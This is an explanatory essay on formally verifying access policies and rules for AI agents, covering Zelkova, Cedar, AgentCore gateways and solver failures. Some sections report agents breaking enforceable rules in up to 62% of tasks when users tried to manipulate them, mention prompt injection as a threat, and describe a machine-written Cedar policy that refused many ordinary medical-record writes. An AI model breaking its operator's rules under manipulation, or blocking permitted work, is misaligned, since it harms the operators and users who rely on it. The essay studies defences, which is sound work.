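AI has increased the number of changes that need checking. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that the number of changes per developer at Meta rose by 51% in a year, and the amount of code in each change more than doubled. This suggests that each developer submits about three times as much code as before. AI agents account for over 80% of the growth.

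Meta responded with RADAR, a system that can approve low-risk changes automatically. It excludes changes that don't qualify, then applies simple rules to the code. A machine-learning model estimates the risk, a language model reviews the change, and further automatic checks run before the change goes in. RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes. When Meta relaxed the limit on estimated risk from the 25th to the 50th percentile, the approval rate rose to about 60%.

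The risk limit is itself a rule that people can amend, and one edit affects many later decisions. Meta could measure the results of relaxing the limit, but no solver could prove in advance that the new limit was safe, because the risk score is a statistical estimate.

Automatic checks also help AI agents improve their work before a person sees it. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) describes a Meta agent that repairs code after a test fails. The agent gets feedback from code analysis and test runs, and a language model filters out poor solutions. Engineers accepted 25.5% of the nearly 1,600 repairs the agent submitted over three months. The rest had also passed the filters, so passing these checks was far from enough to make a change acceptable.

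Meta has also automatically generated new tests for each proposed change. If a test fails, the change may contain a bug, or the test may be based on a wrong assumption about what the code is supposed to do. Similarly, when Zelkova reports new access, its users have to decide whether that access is a mistake or intended.

Facebook's explanations for the 70% fix rate may matter less for AI agents, which don't have to be interrupted in the middle of other work. But their changes are still worth checking at diff time, because a bad change can't do harm before it takes effect.

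### What a billion queries a day counts

Zelkova made about a thousand solver calls a day in its early period and a billion a day five years later, a millionfold increase equivalent to doubling every three months. These figures count solver calls, so they don't show how often customers amend their policies.

One policy can produce many calls. The small policy about networks and organisations, described earlier, took six checks to turn into a list of findings. If four solvers work on each check and AWS counts them separately, that makes 24 calls. A daily scan would generate 8,760 calls a year even if nobody changed the policy.

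The published totals also cover different things. In *Zelkova*, a talk on running the system, Dunham attributes over a billion queries a day to Zelkova alone, although the talk's title says "100 Million+". *SAT and SMT Solving at Cloud Scale* (Whalen, 2023) gives a similar figure for all of AWS, including network checks and reasoning about code and hardware.

AWS does not appear to have published a count of policy changes. The nearest figure comes from Bouchet and colleagues, who report that Block Public Access analysed millions of policies a day in 2020. That figure counts analyses for one service and doesn't show how many of the policies were new or amended. Calcagno and colleagues do report a count of changes, "thousands a day", but these are changes to Facebook's code, and Infer offers weaker guarantees about them than Zelkova does about policies.

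Even without the missing figure, the time per check is enough to estimate how many amendments a solver could handle. At 160 milliseconds each, a thousand checks take less than three minutes, even if they run one after another. Parties negotiating rules for AI systems would be unlikely to agree on a thousand amendments a day. If they could write their rules in a language as simple as the one for access policies, they would spend far more time agreeing on each amendment than waiting for the solver.

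## Handling timeouts, solver upgrades and errors in the model

Most checks finish quickly, but some never produce an answer. When that happens, a sound check can harm the people who rely on it. A tool that answered "unsafe" to every question would be sound but useless, and S3's Block Public Access has a milder form of this problem.

### When a query runs out of time

AWS gives its solvers 30 seconds to answer a query. If none answers in time, S3 treats the bucket (a container for stored files) as public. This fits S3's general approach. According to AWS's *Blocking public access to your Amazon S3 storage*, S3 starts by assuming that a policy is public and then checks whether it qualifies as non-public.

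The consequences depend on the customer's settings. One setting makes S3 reject any new policy that counts as public. If a policy already in force counts as public, another setting limits access to AWS's own services and authorised users from the bucket owner's account.

Suppose the university shares its exams with a partner college that has its own AWS account. The policy names the college and gives access to no other outsiders, so S3 classifies the policy as non-public. If the query later times out, the college loses access, but the university's staff keep theirs and may not notice.

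A bucket that was labeled "not public" yesterday can be labeled "public" today even if nobody edits its policy, because a new version of the solver may be slower on that query and time out. Some smart locks also depend on these checks, and AWS warns that a timeout could lock people out of their homes. AWS therefore considers an upgrade unacceptable if even one customer loses access this way.

### Failing closed and failing open

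S3 fails closed, which means that it refuses access when the check gives no answer. The alternative is to fail open and allow the access. Which mistake results depends on what the policy really says:

| S3's response to a timeout | If the policy is really private | If the policy is really public |
|---|---|---|
| Fail closed | Partners lose access they should have | Strangers stay out |
| Fail open | Partners keep their access | Strangers can get in |

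When S3 fails closed by mistake, it harms legitimate users, who notice quickly and can complain. When a system fails open by mistake, it harms the people whose data is in the files, and they may never find out. Failing open would also benefit anyone who deliberately wrote a policy too complicated to check.

Failing closed is harder to justify for a policy that passed before and hasn't changed. If the formula and the limit are also unchanged, the earlier proof is still valid, and a slower solver is no reason to doubt it. In principle, a system could keep using the old answer, but not for an amended policy, because the amendment produces a new formula.

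The system can also reject a proposed amendment and keep the old policy in force. This mainly inconveniences the amendment's author, who has to rewrite it or wait. But if the amendment was meant to close a leak, rejecting it leaves the leak open. Refusing access can also do harm, as the smart lock shows. Blocking an AI system's action can likewise hurt someone, so people who write rules for these systems would have to decide what should happen after a timeout for each kind of action.

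### Why AWS kept its old solver

AWS originally planned to replace CVC4 with its successor, CVC5. To see whether this was safe, AWS engineers compared the two on about 15,000 hard Zelkova queries, which took between 1 and 30 seconds to solve. In the results, which AWS published in 2022, CVC5 solved some queries on which CVC4 had timed out, but it timed out on others that CVC4 could solve.

The engineers found and fixed a fault in CVC5 that had caused some of the timeouts. Even then, CVC4 was twice as fast on many of the easier problems, which it solved in about a second. Customers wait for the answer when they change a policy, so they would have noticed the difference.

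AWS decided to add CVC5 to its set of solvers and keep CVC4. Since AWS uses the first answer any solver returns, a query that CVC4 could solve in time would still get an answer. But AWS now had to maintain both solvers and fix bugs in old versions. It faced the same choice with the next major version of CVC5, which was also faster on some queries and slower on others.

Other tests also show performance rising and falling between versions. Winterer and Su (2024), in *Validating SMT Solvers for Correctness and Performance via Grammar-Based Enumeration*, ran 61 versions of Z3, CVC4 and CVC5 on eight million small formulas. Z3 solved noticeably fewer formulas from version 4.8.11 onwards with a limit of about 16 milliseconds, but its results stayed roughly constant with a limit of eight seconds. At the longer limit, early versions of CVC5 did worse than CVC4, though later versions recovered. Operators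 therefore have to test each upgrade on their own queries and with their own time limits.

### The same formula in a different order

AWS also tested how much the running time depends on the way a formula is written. For each of the hard queries, its engineers made five shuffled versions with the parts in a different order and the variables renamed. These changes don't affect the meaning. For example, the two formulas below are equivalent:

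```
(A1 ∨ A2) ∧ ¬D1
¬D1 ∧ (A2 ∨ A1)
```

The running times still changed. CVC5 solved more of the original queries than CVC4, but its times varied more after shuffling, and several of the shuffled queries timed out.

The order of constraints can matter because a solver that starts with a difficult string pattern may spend a long time on possibilities that simpler constraints would have excluded.

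AWS had found by trial and error how to write formulas that the solver could handle quickly, and shuffling them undid some of that work. The translation also has to change when AWS adds features to the policy language, so each update could slow down some queries. An amendment can slow them down too, even if it makes a policy simpler, so a timeout is not evidence that the amendment itself is bad.

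### Whether instability can be fixed

Researchers call this sensitivity to small changes instability, and they disagree about how far it can be cured. In 2025, Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues, in *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, proposed that most of the instability users experience comes from faults that engineers can fix. They studied 11 unstable queries in Z3 and found a specific cause for each:

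- Bugs in Z3 caused six, and three patches fixed them all.
- Unsuitable settings caused two.
- Mistaken expectations about how Z3 works caused three.

One of their examples boils down to two statements:

```
A(0) ∨ B(0)
for every x: ¬A(x) ∧ ¬B(x)
```

These contradict each other, because the second rules out both A(0) and B(0). But Z3 returned "unsatisfiable" for only half of the possible search orders and "unknown" for the rest. It was instructed to apply the general rule to a particular x only when A(x) came up. If Z3 made B(0) true first, A(0) no longer mattered to the search, so Z3 never applied the rule to 0. Z3 was working as designed, but the people who write verification tools had expected it to apply the rule anyway.

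These 11 cases support the conjecture without settling it. The researchers picked queries that had puzzled them or that other people had reported, and none came from access policies. Finding the causes took months of training and then several days of work per query.

In a later fix, described in *A Deeper Look at Depth*, Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2026) changed how Z3 decides when to stop applying "for every" rules. They tested the change on 5,500 versions of 55 queries from a benchmark of unstable queries. The number of "unknown" answers fell from 489 to 29, but timeouts only fell from 1,813 to 1,779. The fix probably does little for Zelkova, because its main difficulty is timeouts and its formulas contain no "for every" rules.

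Timeouts may be harder to eliminate. Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, found significant instability in queries from three areas of software, and queries that took longer on average were less stable. They suggest that restructuring queries to run faster would also make them more stable. *Sundance* (2026), which describes a small new solver, lists other remedies, such as rewriting queries in a standard form and removing irrelevant parts, but concludes that none fully solves the problem.

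Some timeouts will almost certainly remain, because matching strings against many patterns is hard for any known method. But that difficulty doesn't explain why merely reordering a formula can slow a solver down, and the case studies suggest that engineers can fix much of this slowdown. They will have to fix the faults one at a time, so operators still need a plan for queries that get no answer.

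### Wrong answers from the solver

A wrong answer is harder to notice than a timeout because it may look just like a right one. It can have three causes: the solver may make a mistake about the formula, the formula may misrepresent the policy, or the limit may fail to express what people want.

A "satisfiable" answer is easy to confirm because the solver supplies an example. If the solver reports that a visitor can read the cs240 answers, a simple program can put that request into the formula and check whether the formula is true.

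An "unsatisfiable" answer comes with no such example, since it means that no request at all makes the formula true. To support it, the solver has to produce a proof, in which every step follows from the formula or from earlier steps by a simple rule. For the repaired course policy, a proof that nobody can read a file from outside the two networks needs only three lines:

```
1. netExists ∧ (net = "campus" ∨ net = "library")     from A1
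2. ¬(netExists ∧ (net = "campus" ∨ net = "library"))  from the question
3. contradiction                                      from 1 and 2
```

Real proofs can be much longer, but a small program can check each step without repeating the solver's search. People then have to trust only this checker, not the much larger solver.

Proofs are valuable because solvers do make mistakes. Winterer and Su found that CVC5 answered "unsatisfiable" when they gave it this formula about a number a:

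```
tan(sin(sin(a))) > a
```

If a is −1, the left side is about −0.923, so the formula is true. An error like this in a policy check could hide a leak. Winterer and Su reported 102 bugs in Z3 and CVC5, including wrong answers, crashes and slowdowns, and the developers confirmed 84 of them. Another serious bug had gone unnoticed for more than a year and a half.

The results were better for strings, which matter most for Zelkova. The tests had triggered no string bugs in either solver for many releases. But each test formula used at most two variables and two constants, so the tests are weaker evidence about long policies.

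Using several solvers reduces timeouts but makes proofs more important. Zelkova accepts the first answer, so one fast but wrong solver is enough to produce a wrong result. AWS wanted CVC5 partly because it can produce proofs. But producing and checking proofs takes time, and AWS wrote in 2022 that SMT solvers were still well behind SAT solvers in this area.

### Errors in the translation

A proof checker can't detect a mistake in translating a policy into a formula, because it would accept a correct proof about the wrong formula. Suppose a deny statement covers `labs/*/notes`, but Zelkova's formula for it mistakenly matches `labs/notes` too. Zelkova could then prove that nobody can read `labs/notes`, even though the engine lets people read it.

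Barnett and colleagues looked for such differences by comparing three accounts of how AWS combines policies: their own formal model, the engine's code and the public documentation. They couldn't run the documentation, so they wrote a program that followed it. They gave the model, the engine and this program the same policies and requests and compared the decisions.

The researchers generated about 1,500 cases that covered the possible combinations of policy types and outcomes, because policies and requests chosen at random would mostly have been unrelated. In each case, every policy either allowed the request, explicitly denied it or didn't mention it.

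The model and the engine gave the same result in every case. The documentation was incomplete in two places, and AWS has since changed it. One gap concerned NotPrincipal, which applies a policy statement to everyone except those it lists. The documentation didn't fully explain how NotPrincipal works with a permissions boundary, which caps what one user or role may do. AWS now warns customers not to use NotPrincipal in a deny statement that affects users or roles with a permissions boundary. Gaps like this matter because customers rely on the documentation when they write their policies.

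The test can't show that the whole translation is correct. It varied whether each policy allowed a request, but not the many ways in which a policy can do so. Barnett and colleagues relied on Zelkova's existing translation for patterns, addresses and other details of individual policies. If Zelkova mistranslated `labs/*/notes`, all 1,500 cases could still agree. The results also apply only to the engine as it was when tested, so AWS would have to repeat the test after changing the engine.

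### Cedar's proofs and random tests

Cedar's developers make more use of proofs. They wrote a model of the language in Lean and proved properties of it, such as that a forbid always overrides a permit. Customers run a separate version written in Rust, a more widely used programming language. This version is about ten times as long as the model and includes features that the model leaves out.

To compare the two, the developers generate millions of random policies, requests and sets of data. A program gives each input to both versions and reports any disagreement. According to *How We Built Cedar*, each type of test runs for six hours every day. This is practical because the model takes a median of only 6 microseconds per decision, compared with 10 for the Rust version.

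By 2024, this method and other random tests had found 21 bugs. In one case, one version measured a string's length in bytes and the other in characters. The developers decided that the string-length feature would confuse users and removed it. Work on the proofs revealed four more bugs, including one that could make Cedar's policy validator run forever. The random tests had missed that bug because they were extremely unlikely to generate an input that triggered it.

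They also missed a mistake in how the Rust version tested whether one entity belonged to another. The effectiveness of random testing depends heavily on the inputs. At one stage, more than a third of the conditions in a typical run were simply "true" or "false", and such conditions test very little. The developers added a generator that reduced their share to about a tenth.

Those proofs covered Cedar's decisions and its validator. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) extends the approach to the translation that produces formulas for the solver. Torlak warns that small translation mistakes can make a check unsound and are hard to catch by testing alone. The proofs revealed several subtle bugs, some in code that simplified formulas. The models took 158 hours and the proofs took 505.

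Changes to Cedar itself require further proofs. Extending the verified translation to dates and times took eight days, and extending it to tags, which are labels attached to data, took four. A customer who amends a policy needs no new proof of the translation, because the existing one covers every valid policy. If parties wrote AI rules in a language like this, they could amend the rules cheaply but would have to pay experts to extend the language.

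Some trust is still necessary. Torlak assumes the solver gives correct answers. The production service is again a Rust version that developers test against the Lean one every day. Zelkova's translation has no comparable machine-checked proof, although Torlak believes the same method could work for it.

### Errors in the stated limit

The limit itself can also be wrong or disputed. Two AWS tools sometimes apply different definitions of "public". If a policy lets everyone perform an action that S3 doesn't support, Block Public Access treats the bucket as public in case S3 adds the action later, but IAM Access Analyzer may not. Both definitions are reasonable, and a solver can't determine which one to use.

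Changing a limit can also affect policies that nobody has edited. When AWS began counting very broad address ranges as public, other accounts could lose access to buckets whose policies used such ranges. This looks the same as a timeout to a partner who loses access.

### How an operator would notice each fault

Each kind of fault leaves different signs:

| Fault | What an operator might notice | How to find the cause |
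|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Access disappears although nobody has edited the policy, perhaps after an upgrade | Look for an unanswered query and rerun it with the old solver |
| Wrong "satisfiable" answer | The reported request doesn't make the formula true | Put the request into the formula |
| Wrong "unsatisfiable" answer | Another solver finds a request, or a checker rejects the proof | Put the other solver's request into the formula |
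| Wrong translation | The formula and the engine disagree about a request | Give the same request and policy to both |
| Wrong limit | The tools agree, but people object to the result | Ask the people responsible for the limit |

An operator who records "no answer" separately from "public" would find it easier to distinguish a timeout from a changed limit. When a check reports a forbidden request, the operator can test that request against the formula and then against the engine. If the request doesn't make the formula true, the solver is wrong. If it does but the engine refuses the request, the translation is either wrong or deliberately approximate. If the engine also grants the request, the policy breaks the limit, and people have to decide whether to change the policy or the limit.

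Faults that make a bad policy pass are harder to notice, because nobody investigates a check that seems to have succeeded. An operator could look for them by testing whether requests that the engine has granted satisfy the policy's formula. If one doesn't, the translation is wrong. The engine handles so many requests that a tiny sample would provide plenty of tests. But this method would reveal a leak only after somebody had used it.

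## Sorting an AI agent's rules by whether they can be checked this way

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by using tools, such as a program that issues refunds. The model only produces text, and when that text calls for a tool, an ordinary program reads it and makes the call. Developers can therefore put an enforcement engine between the agent and its tools that treats every tool call as a request and grants or refuses it.

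AWS argues that the rules belong outside the model because nobody can rely on the model to follow them. The model may make a mistake, or someone may hide a contrary instruction in a message it reads (prompt injection). In either case, the engine still applies the same rules to the resulting call.

### Tool calls as requests

AWS sells such an engine as Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. A gateway intercepts the agent's tool calls and checks them against Cedar policies. AWS announced a preview on 2 December 2025 in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025), and the general release on 3 March 2026 in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

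In an example from AWS, an agent tries to refund $450 on an order. The gateway builds a request from the call:

| Part of the request | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | user-123 | the user's login token |
| Action | process a refund | the name of the tool |
| Resource | this gateway | the gateway |
| Context | order 12345, amount 450 | the arguments the model wrote |

The login token also contains facts about the user, such as a role. A manipulated model can ask for any amount, but it can't change the role. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds quality evaluations and policy controls* gives a sample policy that uses both kinds of information. In simplified form:

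```
permit (principal, action == Action::"process_refund", resource)
when { principal.getTag("role") == "refund-agent"
       && context.input.amount < 200 };
```

Under this policy the gateway refuses the $450 refund, whoever asks for it.

Developers can compare an amended policy with the old one, just as they can for cloud access. AWS's example concerns bulk discounts. The old policy allows them on orders of at least 50 items, except for limited editions. Somebody narrows the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items:

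```
old:  quantity ≥ 50 ∧ ¬limited
new:  quantity ≥ 50 ∧ ¬(limited ∧ quantity > 200)
```

According to the analysis, the new policy is more permissive, even though the extra condition in its text makes it look stricter. For example, an order of 73 limited-edition items satisfies the new formula but not the old one.

According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, a policy can use only the tool's inputs and the caller's identity, except that the classifier-based conditions described below can use the tool's outputs. Suppose an airline forbids its agent to cancel a flight that has already left. If the cancellation tool takes only a ticket number, the request doesn't contain the flight's status, so no Cedar policy at the gateway can apply the rule. The airline would have to add the status to the call or put the check inside the tool.

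### Classifiers for rules that Cedar can't state

In June 2026 AWS added a second kind of condition. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announces that policies can use classifiers, which are trained models that estimate whether a text contains, for example, violent content, a prompt injection or private information. Cedar by itself can test whether a message contains a particular word, but not whether the message is a threat.

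Jinno (2026) gives an example of such a condition in *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*. The classifier gives the text a score from 0 to 1, and the policy refuses the request if the score is above a threshold, which is 0.2 by default for violent content. In one set of tests, Jinno sent the gateway the same Japanese threat to beat somebody up four times, and the gateway refused it three times. Jinno suspects that the score varied around the threshold.

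So the engine applies the threshold exactly, but the same text can get different results. If a company raises the threshold from 0.2 to 0.3, a solver could in principle prove that the new condition never refuses a message the old one would have allowed at the same score. But as with the risk score in Meta's code reviews, the solver couldn't determine which additional messages the change would allow. The company can only estimate this by running the classifier on many messages, and AWS recommends doing so in a mode that records decisions without enforcing them.

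AWS sells both mechanisms, so it evidently doesn't expect Cedar alone to cover what customers want from their agents. The announcement doesn't show how many rules each mechanism would handle.

### How many rules ordinary code can enforce

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, provide the best available count. They first reviewed 80 benchmarks that test whether agents behave safely or securely, and recorded what each one tells the agent to do:

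| What the benchmark states | General-purpose agents | Agents for one domain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety or security rules | 38 | 11 | 49 |
| Only goals with undefined terms | 14 | 5 | 19 |
| Verifiable rules for the agent | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Verifiable rules for single tasks | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Unclear | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 55 | 25 | 80 |

The first two rows make up 85% of the benchmarks. One benchmark, for example, prohibits agents from fulfilling "anything unsafe" but doesn't define "unsafe". In others, the agent is supposed to refuse a request, such as one to forge a passport, even though no stated rule forbids it.

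Some of the domain-specific benchmarks had no written rules, so Hong and colleagues considered inferring rules from the answers that each benchmark counts as correct. They gave up because the answers often conflicted. In one benchmark, the agent is supposed to refuse a question about whether a sales lead is qualified, on privacy grounds, but answer another question that is worded almost identically. Nobody can check an agent against such an inconsistent standard or amend the standard in a controlled way.

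For the second part of the study, they took three policies and asked of each rule whether program code could enforce it. Two came from benchmarks with verifiable rules. The third was for MedAgentBench, a benchmark for agents that work with medical records, which has no safety policy of its own. The researchers had language models write one with 88 rules, partly from an automated analysis of possible hazards. After they excluded sentences that weren't rules for the agent or didn't fit its tools, 126 rules remained:

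| Benchmark | The agent's job | Rules in scope | Enforceable by code |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | airline customer service | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| CAR-bench | voice assistant in a car | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| MedAgentBench | medical records | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| Total | | 126 | 93 (74%) |

The share of rules that code can enforce is 86% for the two policies that came with their benchmarks, but much lower for the machine-written medical policy, which brings down the total. It is hard to tell whether this is because medicine needs more rules that code can't enforce or because language models tend to write vaguer rules.

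Of the 93 enforceable rules, 88 (95%) need only simple measures:

- checking a tool's inputs, for example that the person cancelling a ticket owns it
- rejecting any output that is neither a valid tool call nor a message to the user
- having a program, and not the model, ask the user to confirm
- showing a fixed message after an action instead of one that the model writes

The other five, all medical, require the system to keep track of the order of calls or of where information has gone.

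The 33 remaining rules fall into four groups. Some are about manner, such as staying neutral in tone. Others forbid the agent to make things up. A third group prescribes the order of a conversation, such as asking for the user's details before the details of the trip. Rules in the last group take common sense to apply. For instance, an airline agent may not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and somebody has to judge what counts as asking.

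The 74% figure is for enforcement, and a check like Zelkova's requires more. A program that enforces a rule can look things up in a database or do any calculation, while a solver needs the rule written in a restricted language. Many of the simple rules could probably be written in Cedar if developers supplied the right facts with each call, but Hong and colleagues didn't test this. The share of rules that people could amend and recheck as they do cloud policies may therefore be lower than 74%.

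The source of the facts also matters. In the study's airline system, the ownership check compares the ticket's owner with a user number that the agent adds to the call. If a customer tricks the agent into giving the owner's number, the check passes. AgentCore avoids this by taking the user's identity from the login token.

### The effect on violations and task success

The third part of the study measured what happens when code enforces the rules. The researchers ran agents on the three benchmarks with the full policy in their instructions, once with the checks and once without. They used two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5:

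| Benchmark and model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, without checks | Task success without checks | Task success with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-Bench, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the checks, violations fell to zero everywhere, which was certain in advance because the researchers counted only violations of the rules that the checks enforce. There were also no violations on 50 medical tasks in which the user deliberately tried to make the agent break a rule. Without the checks, the agent broke a rule in 62% of those tasks.

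Task success rose in every row, although the two increases on the airline benchmark were small enough to be chance. These results are more informative, since refusals could have stopped the agent from completing its tasks. Hong and colleagues think the error messages helped. When a check blocks a call and returns the reason, the agent can try something else instead of finishing with a wrong result.

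The two airline rows show that stronger models need the checks less often, and later models will probably break even fewer of these rules. A company that can't tolerate a single wrong transaction still has reason to use the checks, because they add little overhead and don't depend on the model.

### General-purpose agents

All three policies are for agents that do one job with a few tools. General-purpose agents may browse the web, edit files and run commands. None of the 55 benchmarks for them states verifiable rules for the agent as a whole, so there was nothing to classify. Hong and colleagues think the rules are missing because nobody can list in advance everything such an agent might do.

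The tools are also harder to write rules about. A refund tool has a field for the amount, but a shell, which an agent uses to type commands to a computer, has a single field that can contain any command.

In an example from *Tether* (2026), an agent is allowed to read the files in one folder, read and write in a second, and send requests to the code-hosting site GitHub. In three permitted steps, it can take a confidential list of servers from the first folder and send it to GitHub. To refuse the last step, an engine needs a record that the data in the request came from that list. Neither the file permissions nor a Cedar policy provides one. *Tether* describes an engine that tracks where data came from, so rules that depend on this can be enforced, but they require far more machinery than a limit on refunds.

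People can still set coarse limits for general-purpose agents, such as which folders an agent may open, and solvers can check these easily. But these limits don't cover the many harmful things an agent can do inside the folders it may open.

### An 88-rule medical policy in Cedar

Hong and colleagues enforced only 23 of the 88 medical rules in their experiment, partly because some of the others required medical knowledge they didn't have. Adam Mondl and two colleagues at Sondera, a company that develops software for enforcing agent policies, tried to cover more of them. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, they had language models translate the policy into Cedar. They also added rules from the code of the earlier experiment, and then applied everything to recordings of the earlier runs:

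| Recorded runs | Broke one of the 23 rules | Refused by Cedar | Refused by Cedar, among runs that tried to write to a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks, plain web requests | 39.0% | 30.3% | 100% (89 of 89) |
| Ordinary tasks, one tool per operation | 23.0% | 57.7% | 94.0% (79 of 84) |
| Ordinary tasks, the 23 rules enforced | 0% | 55.7% | 98.8% (85 of 86) |
| Hostile users, plain web requests | 78.0% | 72.0% | 100% (34 of 34) |
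| Hostile users, one tool per operation | 62.0% | 82.0% | 100% (33 of 33) |
| Hostile users, the 23 rules enforced | 0% | 85.7% | 100% (32 of 32) |

Mondl and colleagues attribute the high refusal rates to their wider coverage of the policy. This may be partly true, but a policy that refused every write would do even better in the last column. They didn't measure whether agents could still do their work, and couldn't have done so with recordings, because a recorded agent can't respond to a refusal. The figures therefore don't show which refusals were correct and which were excessive.

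At least some of these refusals seem excessive. The first three rows cover ordinary tasks in which no user was trying to break a rule, yet almost no run that tried to write to a record got through. In the second row, Cedar also refused a call in 94 of the 216 runs that never tried to write anything.

Two rules that require confirmation before any write account for many of the refusals. Each fired 416 times, though only 358 runs in the experiment attempted a write. Both check whether the agent has restated the patient's identity and the user has agreed. In live use, an agent that received this refusal might ask for confirmation and continue, as Hong and colleagues observed with their own checks.

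Other refusals would be harder to get around. One rule, which fired 346 times, blocks every tool call after a tool error, even a harmless lookup. Two other rules together block every non-urgent order that states a priority. The first, copied from the earlier experiment's code, blocks any order whose stated priority isn't "stat", the medical term for immediate. The second blocks "stat" unless the user has asked for urgency.

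A floor would expose this. Without one, a rising refusal rate can look like progress. If the hospital had written a rule that doctors must be able to place a routine order for a confirmed patient, a solver would have returned that order as a counterexample.

The policy also leaves out the rules that require judging text, such as the one against claiming success without verifying it. For this reason, four of the policy's eight sections have no Cedar rules.

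### Rules about earlier steps

Many of the medical rules depend on what happened before the current call: whether the user has confirmed, whether the same entry already exists, or whether the last tool call failed. Cedar is stateless, meaning its decision depends only on the current request and the data supplied with it.

According to *VIGIL* (2026), a rule about earlier steps usually has to pick out the relevant steps, put them in order, and connect them through a shared value. The rule "Sell shares only after approval" has to do all three, including the last, because an approval for one company's shares shouldn't permit the sale of another's.

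Mondl and colleagues worked around the problem by using a separate program that reads the history and supplies about twenty facts to Cedar, such as "this call is a duplicate". Some of these facts are rough. For example, to determine whether the user has checked for allergies, the program searches the user's messages for certain words, such as "reviewed". As with the download counter described earlier, a proof about the policy doesn't cover the program that supplies the facts.

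AWS took another route in August 2026 with Dogwood, a language that adds conditions on earlier calls to Cedar. AWS's *Temporal policies* shows the rule about shares, which in simplified form reads:

```
permit SellShares when
  within the last hour, ApproveSale returned approved = true
  for the same stock and the same number of shares
```

The gateway now records each call and consults the record. But InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that Cedar's analysis tools don't support these conditions, so developers who use the conditions can no longer have their policies formally analysed. AWS therefore created a separate language and left Cedar unchanged.

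The loss matters because small amendments to history rules can have large effects. InfoQ describes a cap of $5,000 on transfers. If an agent starts three $2,000 transfers at the same moment, a policy that adds up completed transfers lets them all through, because the total is still zero when each request arrives. If the policy adds up requested transfers instead, the gateway refuses the third because it brings the total to $6,000. The two policies differ by one word, and a comparison of old and new versions should catch that kind of change.

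A solver can't handle such rules in the usual way because, as with the permission leaks described earlier, a counterexample may be a sequence of any length. The order and timing of the calls can matter too. This doesn't put every history rule out of reach. If a rule needs only a few remembered yes-or-no facts, such as whether the tests have passed, a program can keep those facts and a solver can check the rest:

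```
deploy ⇒ testsPassed
```

Somebody then has to show that the program keeps its facts correctly. *LEANGUARD* (2026) does something similar for a language with history rules. It proves that its evaluator gives the right answer for every possible history, and the computer checks the proofs when it builds the policy. Like AWS's proofs about its own policy engine, these proofs guarantee that the engine applies an amended rule as written, but not that the rule is right.

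The written rule can also fall short of what people meant. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* describes a company whose tests must pass before its agent releases new software. The sample policy requires only that the agent has run the tests, so it would allow a release even if the tests failed.

Amending a history rule also resets the history that other rules rely on. AWS groups calls into sessions, and a rule can use only the history of the current session. When developers add or change a history rule, AWS ends all open sessions because the recorded history no longer matches the rules, and the agent has to start again with an empty record. Suppose a hospital forbids its agent to contact outside services once it has read a patient's chart. After an amendment to some other history rule, the new session has no record that the agent read the chart, but the chart may still be in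 the text the model is working from. The gateway would then let the agent send it out. Running totals also restart from zero. These gaps become more frequent as people amend such rules more often, unless they also restart the agent or carry the important facts over.

### A sorting procedure

These differences suggest an order in which to examine a proposed rule. The questions below start with the features that put a rule furthest out of a solver's reach:

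1. Can the agent break the rule just by talking, without calling a tool?
2. Does it depend on what happens after the call?
3. Does somebody have to judge what a text means?
4. Does it depend on earlier calls?

If the answer to all four is no, the rule is about the present request. Here are five rules that an online shop might want for its customer-service agent:

| Rule | First "yes" | What can enforce it | What a solver can prove about an amendment |
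|---|---|---|---|
| Refund less than $200 at a time | none | a Cedar policy | whether any possible call gains or loses permission |
| Refund at most $500 a day to one customer | question 4 | Dogwood, or Cedar with a running total from another program | with Cedar, the effect of the new limit, but not that the total is right |
| Send no threatening e-mails | question 3 | a classifier with a threshold | whether the threshold is stricter |
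| Do nothing that increases fraud | question 2 | no direct check, only substitutes such as refund limits | whether the substitute is stricter |
| Never tell a customer that a refund has gone through when it hasn't | question 1 | a fixed message after each refund, or a classifier on replies | nothing about what the agent says |

The first two rules show why a shop may need more than one kind. An agent that can refund only $199 at a time can still pay out $1,990 in ten calls, and no rule about single requests will stop it.

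The shop could also split the e-mail rule into a part that needs judgement and a part that doesn't. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a system that first turns free text into labelled events and then applies exact rules to the labels. The shop could amend the rules about what follows a "threat" label and check them formally, but it would still have to test the labelling. The fraud rule is harder to split because it would require predicting how customers will behave.

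People can also move a rule into an easier group by rewriting it. Hong and colleagues suggest replacing the rule about offering compensation with one that blocks the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A program can apply this without judgement. But a customer who writes "I want my money back" would get nothing, and the agent could still promise compensation in conversation. If several parties had agreed on the original rule, they would have to decide whether to accept the replacement.

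## Turning an amended rule in plain language into a checked policy

When people agree to amend a rule, they usually agree on a sentence. A solver needs a formula, so somebody has to translate the sentence first, and the translation can go wrong before any check begins. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, give the example of a rule that finance managers can pay invoices only in business hours, and only with approval unless they are on the corporate network. The exception should lift only the need for approval, but it is easy to write a policy in which it lifts both requirements:

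```
intended:  hours ∧ (approved ∨ network)
mistaken:  (hours ∧ approved) ∨ network
```

A solver can prove that the second formula allows more than the first, and return a payment made from the corporate network at midnight as a counterexample. But it can only compare formulas, so it can't determine which one matches the sentence's meaning. Translating the sentence again would help only if the new translation didn't repeat the mistake.

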